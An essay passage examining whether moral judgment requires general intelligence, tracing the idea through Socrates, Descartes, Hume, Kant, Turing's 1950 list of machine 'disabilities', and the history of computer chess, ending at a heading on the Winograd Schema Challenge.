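# Why moral judgment was assumed to arrive only with general intelligence

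## What the assumption says and where it came from

Since the beginnings of artificial intelligence, many people have supposed that a machine could judge right and wrong only once it could think about nearly everything else. On this view, a machine learns to calculate, then to play games and translate, and begins to see why a promise is worth keeping only when it matches people across most fields. The converse idea is that a machine that intelligent would surely see what is right, and would perhaps do it. Authors seldom put either idea forward as a thesis. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe an "unspoken assumption" that better performance brings morality with it, and their experiments found that ordinary people do draw this inference. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer moral questions fluently. Whether that refutes the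 assumption depends on which part of it is meant.

### Three claims in one

The assumption contains at least three claims. In each, general intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems in most fields where people can.

- The necessity claim: nothing can make moral judgments without general intelligence.
- The sufficiency claim: a generally intelligent agent will be able to make sound moral judgments.
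- The motivation claim: a generally intelligent agent will also want to act morally.

Suppose a program can read accounts of quarrels between neighbours and give a verdict on who was in the wrong, but can do nothing else, not even add two numbers. If its verdicts count as moral judgments, the necessity claim is false. This does not affect the sufficiency and motivation claims, because they concern only generally intelligent agents, and the program is not generally intelligent.

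A visitor might master physics, contract law and Portuguese in a month but be unable to see how breaking a promise differs from breaking a twig. Such a visitor would refute the claim that general intelligence is sufficient for moral judgment, though it could still be necessary. The visitor might also want to do the right thing but be unable to tell what it is, so wanting to act morally doesn't guarantee sound judgment either.

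A skilled swindler is a problem only for the motivation claim. His moral judgment is sound, since he knows exactly what he owes the people who trust him and can predict when they will feel wronged, but he takes their money anyway. Swindlers are also familiar, unlike the visitor, so anyone who defends the motivation claim has to explain them from the start.

### Knowing, judging, caring and being responsible

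What the assumption claims depends on how broadly "moral judgment" is defined. In the broad sense, a moral judgment is any verdict that an act, person or state of affairs is right, wrong, good or bad, with or without reasons. Moral knowledge is the ability to recognise which considerations matter morally and what people hold to be right or wrong. An anthropologist can have extensive moral knowledge about a village without making any moral judgments of her own. Moral motivation is being moved to act on a moral judgment, which is what the swindler lacks.

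Moral responsibility is different from the ability to make moral judgments. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the two standard philosophical conditions for responsibility. The epistemic condition concerns what the agent should have known at the time. The control condition requires that the agent, when acting, could respond to reasons for and against the action, including moral ones. A four-year-old who says that hitting is unfair has made a moral judgment, but few people would hold her fully responsible for most of what she does. So a machine could make moral judgments without anyone having grounds to blame it for its actions.

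Some philosophers use "judgment" much more narrowly. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks reserves the term for thoughts about what is right or good in a sense that no formula captures. Sparks points out that such thoughts are odd because they are attempts to get something right, like beliefs, but also move people to act, like desires, and a widely accepted doctrine holds that nothing can be both a belief and a desire. They are valuable because they let an agent step back from any goal and ask whether pursuing it would be good. Someone who treated every moral question as a question about maximising happiness would not be making moral judgments in this sense, even if maximising happiness were the right policy, because they could never wonder whether it was.

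On Sparks's definition, the program that rules on neighbours' quarrels probably makes no moral judgments, and the claim that moral judgment requires general intelligence looks much easier to defend. But this is partly because of the definition itself, since an agent that can question any goal under any description is already close to being a general thinker. The broad sense of moral judgment has the advantage that evidence about actual machines can count for or against the claim.

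"Intelligence" has a similar ambiguity. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has. A chess program has it in one small domain. Its makers supply the goal of winning, and it gets better at winning without evaluating that goal. Müller and Cannon contrast this with general intelligence of the human kind, which on their account includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to think that this was a poor way to spend a life. If general intelligence includes such reflection by definition, the definition already assumes part of the sufficiency claim. If it is only instrumental skill across many fields, the claim needs separate support. The same ambiguity affects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

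### Socrates and Descartes

The view that knowing the good is enough for doing it goes back at least to Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks the sophist Protagoras whether anyone who has learned what is good and bad could be swayed into acting against that knowledge. Protagoras agrees that nobody could. Socrates then raises the objection that most people think many who know what is best do something else because pleasure overcomes them.

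Plato's Socrates answers that people call certain pleasures bad only because disease or poverty follows, and call surgery and hard training good only because health follows. Good and bad therefore consist of pleasure and pain over the long run. A man who drinks and then falls ill has chosen a smaller pleasure over a larger one, which nobody would do if they had measured both correctly. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree", and that no one willingly pursues what they think is evil.

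If the argument works, moral judgment always comes with moral motivation, and the swindler must be making a mistake about his own good. That would establish only half of the motivation claim, because the knowledge Socrates has in mind is knowledge of good and bad, a kind of measuring, which a brilliant geometer might lack. Getting from intelligence to virtue also requires the sufficiency claim. The argument also depends on equating the good with the pleasant, which Protagoras at first declines to grant. On necessity, Socrates argues that courage requires wisdom about what is and isn't dreadful, so the most ignorant people cannot be the most courageous. But this makes knowledge a condition of virtue, not general intelligence a condition of moral judgment.

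The argument that lends itself best to the necessity claim comes from René Descartes, who was not discussing moral judgment. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a human being. First, a machine might utter words when someone touched it in the right place, but it could never arrange words to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said. Second, a machine might do some things better than people do, but it would fail at others, because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. Descartes thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements to act in all the occurrences of life as reason lets people act. The phrase is an older idiom for impossible in practice and has nothing to do with ethics.

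Something close to the necessity claim follows from Descartes's tests if we add the premise that moral questions can arise in any of the occurrences of life, because a machine without universal reason could not handle them all. Descartes did not add that premise. He also did not take a machine's success at one task as a sign of mind, since a clock measures time more exactly than any person and has no reason. His tests have no bearing on sufficiency or motivation. Language models now reply appropriately to most of what people type to them, so one of the two things Descartes thought impossible for a machine has already happened.

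### Hume and Kant

Several British moral rationalists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries openly defended the sufficiency claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* names Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy, who held that people make moral evaluations by reason alone. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) quotes a passage in which David Hume, their best-known critic, described their position as the view that there are eternal standards of fitness, "the same to every rational being that considers them". If that were so, a rational machine that considered these standards would find them too. A moral realist today can argue similarly. Myers and Everett note that if moral truths are facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a more intelligent agent should discover them more easily.

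Hume's reply begins with motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divides reasoning into two kinds. One traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. Arithmetic motivates nobody by itself; a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. The other kind discovers causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another doesn't motivate a person unless they already care about one of the two. The motive always comes from a passion, which reason can only direct. This is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions" and says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

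This directly contradicts the motivation claim. Hume then uses the same point to argue against sufficiency. Morals influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so Hume concludes that the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason". A pure reasoner with no passions would never arrive at them. It could presumably still learn which acts people condemn, since that is a matter of fact, and so have a good deal of moral knowledge while caring about none of it. Hume's argument does not address the necessity claim.

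Hume also tries to explain why the opposite view is so tempting. Some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, someone who sees a thoughtful person act well out of kindness will tend to attribute the act to the person's thinking.

The argument has never settled the matter. Myers and Everett cite Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others, for the opposite view, that awareness of a moral reason is enough to motivate a rational agent. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change. A follower of Hume can accept this and reply that some other passion caused the change.

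Immanuel Kant gave reason far more authority. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act on the *idea* of a law. He writes in the preface that the rule against lying binds all rational beings, not only humans. This is a sort of necessity claim, but about reason rather than general intelligence. These passages do not show that he thought more intelligent beings would be morally better, so Müller and Cannon are right to call that view a "(presumed) Kantian thesis."

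Kant requires little reasoning, though. A man in difficulties might wonder whether he may borrow money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. He need only ask whether he could want everyone in difficulties to do the same, and he will see that promises would then be worthless because nobody would believe them. Kant insists that this takes no "far-reaching penetration" and that the most ordinary person can do it. So he accepts a version of the sufficiency claim, that any rational being can tell what its duty is, but he gives no reason to expect moral judgment to improve as intelligence rises.

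Kant rejects the motivation claim, at least for beings like us. He holds that the human will does not always follow what reason recognises as right, and that only a perfectly good will would do so of itself. Intelligence without a good will can become "extremely bad and mischievous", and coolness makes a villain more dangerous. To illustrate instrumental intelligence, he observes that the instructions by which a physician cures and those by which a poisoner kills are of equal value as means to their ends. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he separates reason that serves other incentives from reason that lays down laws unconditionally, and ties accountability only to the second.

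Kant also gave the long-influential example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone, including children, the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper treats his customers honestly, but not from duty. In discussions of machines, the corresponding distinction is between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations.

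### What people expected of machines

None of these philosophers explicitly asserted that moral judgment requires general intelligence, and few later authors have. Some make a claim that is easily confused with it. Sparks argues that a *good* general intelligence would have to make moral judgments. In chess, a good move is just one that makes winning more likely, but a machine that acts across the whole of life has no such definition of "good", and it cannot simply copy human preferences, since people have at times preferred terrible things. This is an argument that generality requires moral judgment, which is the converse of the necessity claim that moral judgment requires generality, and one can accept either without the other.

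Others went further than the necessity claim and held that no machine would ever judge morally, however intelligent it became. In 1950, Alan Turing included telling right from wrong in a list of things that people said machines could never do. Descartes's philosophy implies the same conclusion, because he thought that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God had to create it separately.

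Still others expected moral machines to need a theory written out by hand. According to Sparks, people who talk of "putting ethical principles into machines" usually mean a system that follows one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's, and the main debate has been whether anyone can state such a theory precisely enough for a computer. This expectation fits poorly with the necessity claim, because a fairly narrow program might be able to apply the theory once someone had written it down. A defender of the necessity claim would have to reply that working out who gets hurt and what counts as a promise, as applying the theory requires, already takes a general understanding of the world.

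Language models came by another route. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. The text includes advice columns, court rulings, novels and family arguments, so predicting it well means picking up a great deal about what people praise and blame, even though nobody writes an ethical theory into the network at this stage. A network trained only in this way continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so the developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples pair requests with good responses. In learning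 from human ratings, people compare alternative answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that second network. Myers and Everett say that today's more capable models tend to agree with human moral intuitions mostly because of this later training, related methods and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They note that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. A sound moral answer from a chatbot may therefore come partly from the text and partly from the raters, and we cannot tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

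## Turing's 1950 list of things machines could never do

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) includes a list of things that machines supposedly cannot do, among them telling right from wrong. Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of the theory of computing, thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play this "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He then answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines, and the list appears under the fifth, "Arguments from Various Disabilities".

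Turing described critics who grant that a machine can do everything he has mentioned but insist that it will never do X. He gave sixteen examples of X. According to these critics, a machine could never be kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, have initiative or a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, or make mistakes. It could never fall in love, make someone fall in love with it, or enjoy strawberries and cream. It also couldn't learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself, behave as variously as a person does, or do anything really new.

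Someone who grants that a machine could have every other ability, but denies that it could tell right from wrong, rejects the sufficiency claim. On this view, nothing would give a machine moral judgment, including general intelligence.

Turing did not say who had made this complaint about right and wrong. One possible source is a June 1949 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, which *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes at length. The editorial's writer asked where a mechanical mind would get its "standards of right and wrong", and answered that they could come only from individual and social conditioning and so have no more than personal validity. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described giving three machines the same problem and accepting the majority's answer. The writer took this as a picture of ethics in a world of machines, and warned that ethics by majority leads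 to the concentration camp. The writer also criticised Turing by name, so Turing may well have had the editorial in mind. But the writer was worried about whether moral standards can be valid if minds are mechanical, and that problem would apply to people too if their minds were mechanical.

### An induction from cranes and typewriters

Turing observed that people usually offer no support for these statements. He thought they had reached them by induction, mostly without noticing. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and none does very much. He concludes that machines are like this by nature. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits came from the very small storage capacity of the machines people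 had seen, so there was no reason to expect them in machines with more storage.

This removes the grounds for the belief but doesn't show that it is false. In *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays remarked that there is perhaps no reason in principle why an elephant should not have wings. Nobody would know for fifty years whether anyone could build a computer that played the imitation game well. Turing more or less agreed. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

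Turing discussed several of the items. He thought someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. To him, the inability mattered only because it contributed to others, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine being friendly the way two people are.

The claim that machines cannot make mistakes seemed to him to confuse two things. An error of functioning happens when a fault makes a machine do something other than what its designers intended. An error of conclusion happens when a machine in perfect order produces a falsehood, and nothing prevents that: it could type "0 = 1" all day. In the imitation game a machine would even make arithmetical errors on purpose, so that its accuracy didn't give it away. (In one of Turing's own specimen exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621, which is a hundred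 too low.)

Turing answered the claim that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought by pointing out that people working with a machine that is solving *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0 would naturally call the equation its subject matter. A machine that helps to write its own programs, or predicts the effect of a change in its own structure, is its own subject matter in the same sense. He dismissed the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour as another way of saying that they lack storage. He discussed whether a machine could do something new under a separate objection.

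Turing never came back to right and wrong, but we shouldn't read much into that. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves quotes Turing's friend and student Robin Gandy, who remembered that Turing wrote the paper quickly, as propaganda, and read parts of it aloud with a giggle. Turing may have discussed only the items he had something amusing to say about. His diagnosis covers right and wrong anyway. A crane can't tell right from wrong or even one object from another, but neither failure shows what a machine with a large memory could do.

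### Jefferson's demand that a machine should feel

Turing also suspected that many of these complaints were really about consciousness. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do one of the things on the list usually does little to impress people, because any method it used would have to be mechanical and therefore seems "really rather base". Suppose a program gives a sensible verdict on a broken promise, and its makers then explain that it works by calculating the most probable next word. Many people would stop calling the verdict a judgment, even though the verdict itself was the same. This resembles the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

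Learning a machine's method is sometimes a good reason to reconsider what it has done, for instance if the program turns out to have stored that one answer in advance. That the method is mechanical is a much worse reason, because a full description of a judge's nerve cells would sound rather base too.

Turing had in mind Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. In a lecture in June 1949, Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by shuffling symbols at random, and also know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or misery at its mistakes. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance". According to Gonçalves, *The Times* sent Turing a telegram asking him to call, and he told the paper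 that he didn't think you could draw the line even at sonnets. He added that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

Turing replied that Jefferson's standard, taken to the extreme, would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people keep to the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined giving the sonnet-writing machine an oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's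 day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy contrivance.

An examiner could question a moral verdict in the same way. If a program condemns a man for breaking a promise to meet a friend, the examiner can add that he stopped to pull a child out of a river, then change the story so that he stopped only to watch someone else do it. A program that had only memorised the sentence "breaking promises is wrong" would soon fail this questioning.

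Mays argued that Jefferson did not have to choose between solipsism and the imitation game, because people can have indirect knowledge of other minds. He also took Jefferson's claim to be about causes. The appearance of a sonnet doesn't show that thoughts and feelings produced it, since a bank of relays or monkeys at typewriters might have. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it," Mays wrote. For example, a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgment.

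Mays was right about solipsism. The ordinary view is that we infer other people's feelings from their behaviour and their likeness to ourselves, and a computer shares only the behaviour. His comparison with picking winners using a pin is less persuasive, because a pin can't produce a season of winners and an explanation of why the ground was too soft for the favourite. Long questioning can make luck and parroting very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a machine that answers everything well and feels nothing.

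Jefferson's "because" also combines two demands. A work or a verdict must come from the right source, and that source must be something felt. A verdict can meet the first demand without meeting the second. A benefits officer who feels nothing about the applicant can still decide the claim on its merits, and so has moral competence. A machine without feelings might conceivably have it as well.

### What someone can check in 2026

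Turing's list mixes items about performance, which people can settle by looking at what the machine does, regardless of how it does it, with items about inner states, which depend on what the machine feels or experiences, if anything. For example, making someone fall in love with the machine is about performance, while falling in love is about an inner state.

Mays thought that X was generally a psychological term or a value judgment, and that it made no sense to apply such words to machines. But his quotation from the list stops at strawberries and cream, and leaves out learning from experience, using words properly, diversity of behaviour and doing something new, which fit his description worst.

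Several of the performance items are no longer in dispute. Computers constantly make errors of conclusion, as when a language model confidently states something false, and the usual complaint about machines is now that they make too many mistakes. Machines also show diversity of behaviour, since a single model can write a sonnet, repair a program and advise on a tenancy dispute. Turing was roughly right to connect this diversity with storage. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, and he guessed that playing the imitation game well would need no more than a thousand million. Language models that run on a phone often take up more than that. But he was too optimistic in treating storage as all that mattered, because a large empty memory does nothing, and he himself said that the main problem was programming.

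People do fall in love with chatbots, as their words and actions show. Whether any machine has fallen in love or enjoyed strawberries and cream is as unclear as it was in 1950. A language model will write that it enjoys them if asked. Mays anticipated this, and said that we would not attach the same significance to "I enjoy strawberries and cream" from a machine as from a person, since there might be a gramophone record inside. The difficulty is worse with language models, because they learned from text full of people describing what they like. They would produce such sentences whether or not they enjoyed anything, and there is no agreed test that would tell us more.

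### "Something really new"

The last item on the list goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished. She said the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The physicist Douglas Hartree repeated her remark in 1949 to object to the phrase "electronic brain". He said that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, but he left open whether someone might one day build a machine that learned.

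Gonçalves argues that Hartree's opposition helped push Turing towards learning machines. He finds no reference to machine learning in Turing's writings before November 1946, when a newspaper interviewed the two men together. In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

Turing replied to Lovelace in the 1950 paper that nobody can be certain his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He added that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out hastily what to expect of them. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine, and said this led back to the argument from consciousness. He also blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians,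 who assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, working out consequences would never produce anything new.

His colleague Max Newman proposed a harder test. Turing and others' *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of a Manchester seminar in October 1949, records Newman's view that logic could not settle the matter. He said it rested on a belief that a machine can do nothing "radically new", which people would have to test by experiment. For Newman, the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of formal proof.

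In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In December 2026 the LessWrong author djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

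People set most of these problems, and Gödel did more than solve a problem he was given. But machines have also produced new ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Any sense of "really new" that includes most of what human mathematicians publish would probably include these ideas too, unless it requires the author to have felt something.

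The argument ended because a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and a theorem is true however crude the method used to find its proof. For some of these results, a computer has checked the proof as well.

### No rulebook covers every case

The eighth objection Turing considered, the "Argument from Informality of Behaviour", bears more directly on ethics than anything he wrote about the list. Turing accepted its premise that nobody can write down what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. For example, a rule may require drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it could cause further difficulty.

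Some people argued that human beings cannot be machines because a machine follows a definite set of rules and people have no set that covers every situation. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that someone can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by a complete set of laws of behaviour. Observation could not rule out such laws either. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

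Morality is full of cases like the faulty traffic light. Most people think they should keep promises and can also name promises they should break, but no one has produced a full list of the exceptions. If Turing was right, this doesn't prevent a machine from making moral judgments, because a machine can obey exact laws of behaviour without containing a code of conduct. Language models fit this description, since every step inside them is arithmetic, yet nobody can inspect one and read off its rule about promises.

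His concession gives some support to the necessity claim. If no rulebook covers every case, a narrow program that applies one will eventually meet a case its programmers did not foresee, and handling that case sensibly may take wide knowledge of the world. Descartes made a similar point when he called reason a universal instrument. However, this shows only that *good* judgment across all of life needs breadth. A program that judged most quarrels between neighbours well but could not resolve the rest would still be making moral judgments, as do people who are baffled by hard cases.

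### The moral item on the list

"Tell right from wrong" can be read as a test of performance, which a machine passes if it sorts acts into right and wrong in a way that people find acceptable. Language models now do this over a wide range of cases, so on this reading the critics were wrong to say that no machine ever would. But the evidence is less conclusive than in mathematics, where people can check a proof line by line. For a verdict on a broken promise, they can check whether it agrees with their own views and whether it holds up under further questions.

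The worry in the *British Medical Journal* applies here too. When developers train a model on human writing and human ratings, it acquires its standards through something very like social conditioning, with majorities playing a large part. Whether this discredits the model's standards depends on whether people acquire theirs in a better way, and Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching applies to a moral upbringing as much as to mathematics.

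Telling right from wrong can also mean more than answering moral questions correctly, as it does when a lawyer says that a defendant could not do it. Many people would say that someone who can list wrongs but has never felt guilt or indignation doesn't really know what "wrong" means. In this sense, the item belongs with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, and good answers won't settle whether a machine can do it.

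The imitation game would be a poor way to decide either question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* raises the possibility of machines that refuse, for moral reasons, to lie or pretend. An interrogator could identify one immediately by asking whether it was a machine. A machine willing to deceive would say no, and would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to be more convincing. Later researchers have devised moral versions of the game in which this problem matters less.

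Turing proposed a way to teach a machine to behave, though he did not present it as ethics. He would build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals that made it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. These signals did not presuppose that the machine had feelings. They conveyed very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving it facts and orders. Turing suggested building the machine so that it automatically carried out any imperative it classed as "well established". For example, if it had stored the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, it would start its homework when the teacher told it to.

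Such a machine always does what it accepts it should do, just as Socrates believed that people who know what is good always do it. But the machine does so because of its wiring, and a builder could leave that wiring out of an equally clever machine, which would then accept the same imperatives without acting on them.

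## Chess and other tasks once thought to need general intelligence

Turing's critics held that no machine would ever do certain things. Many people in artificial intelligence thought instead that a machine could do hard tasks, but only by becoming generally intelligent. The necessity claim is this second view applied to moral judgment. The view was wrong about chess, since programs without general intelligence came to beat the best human players.

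### Why chess seemed to need a general thinker

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This view came partly from the prestige of chess, which, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Western societies have traditionally seen as the height of intellectual skill. Simon and later John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in their early research.

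Another reason to think chess needed general intelligence was that no machine could examine every continuation to the end of the game. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side can go about 1.5 million ways. A good player has to ignore nearly all of these continuations, and knowing which to ignore looks a lot like understanding. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, NSS, considered only moves that served some goal, such as keeping the king safe. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty.

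In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would be able to beat anyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He based this on his view that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", or to stop following the rules of an activity and look at it from outside. He added that this was a personal opinion and might change.

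Hofstadter named a specific feat and said that no narrow program would ever achieve it, so a single program could prove him wrong. Few authors have been nearly as clear in claiming that moral judgment requires general intelligence.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later published an account of how it worked. Deep Blue relied on search and evaluation, apart from a stored library of openings.

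The search started from the position on the board and followed the legal moves, the replies to them and so on, usually to a depth of about a dozen single moves and much further where one side was forcing the play. The evaluation then scored the position at the end of each line by adding up thousands of weighted features, such as the pieces each side had left and how exposed the kings were. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming the opponent would choose the reply worst for the program and taking the best-scoring move on its own turns. A move that won a bishop but allowed checkmate therefore got the score of the checkmate.

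A shortcut called alpha-beta let the program skip most of the search. Once it found a reply that made a move worse than one it had already examined, it dropped that move, because checking the remaining replies could not make the move any better. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Newell and Simon were among several people who invented this method independently. Deep Blue used hundreds of purpose-built chips to examine between 100 and 200 million positions a second.

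Nothing in this resembles jumping out of the system. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine had no concept of strategy or of a fork. It could not answer what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, which the rules make impossible. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

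Davis called Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved but thought he had been right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won that first match by stepping back from the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploiting them. Fifteen months later this approach was no longer enough to win. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and said that a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more adaptable than one who can't. That is very plausible, but it doesn't support Hofstadter's guess, which was about chess.

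Hofstadter quickly changed his mind, telling *The New York Times* in February 1996, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play without thinking deeply, just as people can fly without flapping wings. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him later dismissing Deep Blue's very good chess with "so what?" because it had taught him nothing about how Kasparov sees a board. McCarthy was also disappointed, and wrote in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies.

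McCarthy also explained why the method doesn't carry over easily. In a passage that Chess Programming Wiki quotes, he says that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves. Chess also has an agreed way to tell who won. A quarrel between neighbours has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to decide the winner, so the success of search in chess is no reason to think it would work for moral judgment. But chess does show that even people who know a task well can wrongly think it needs general intelligence.

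### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had said for years that AI researchers were not on the road to general intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write this down as facts and rules. A chess master, for example, first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then begins to count out alternatives.

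Much of this has held up. Strong players do consider very few moves. The founders' timetables were badly wrong, and most attempts to write out common sense by hand produced programs that failed outside their prepared examples.

On chess, though, Dreyfus took the way people do a task to be the way anything must do it. He doubted that counting out could make up for the lack of insight, because the alternatives multiply so fast, and with enough speed and alpha-beta it could. (He had himself lost a game to an MIT program in 1967. AI researchers enjoyed this very much, although beating an amateur hardly refutes a theory of expertise.)

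Dreyfus also put translation between natural languages and the solving of riddles in a class of "nonformal" activities that could not be programmed. Language models now do both without having bodies. They learned from examples rather than hand-written rules, so Dreyfus's objection to such rules still stands, but he was wrong about what computers can't do. Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour had allowed for machines that do such tasks without being given explicit rules for them.

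### The AI effect and "AI-complete"

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, observed in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter quoted a version of Tesler's remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contains his guess about chess.

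This is the AI effect, and people who mention it usually mean to accuse someone of bias. The accusation is sometimes fair, but the chess case suggests a more innocent explanation for some of the effect. Before Deep Blue, nobody knew whether a program could beat the world champion without being able to do much else. Once Deep Blue had done so, it would have been odd to keep treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

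In the 1980s researchers began to call certain problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would be as hard as making a machine as intelligent as a person. Vision and language understanding were standard examples. Hofstadter in effect thought that championship chess was AI-complete, and the necessity claim is close to the claim that moral judgment is AI-complete too.

The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation, which makes it sound more rigorous than it is. When computer scientists call a problem NP-complete, they have a proof that a fast method for it could be converted into a fast method for every problem in a large class. Nobody has a comparable proof that a program that understands jokes could be converted into one that can run a shop. People who call a task AI-complete are guessing that no narrower method exists, usually because nobody has thought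 of one.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

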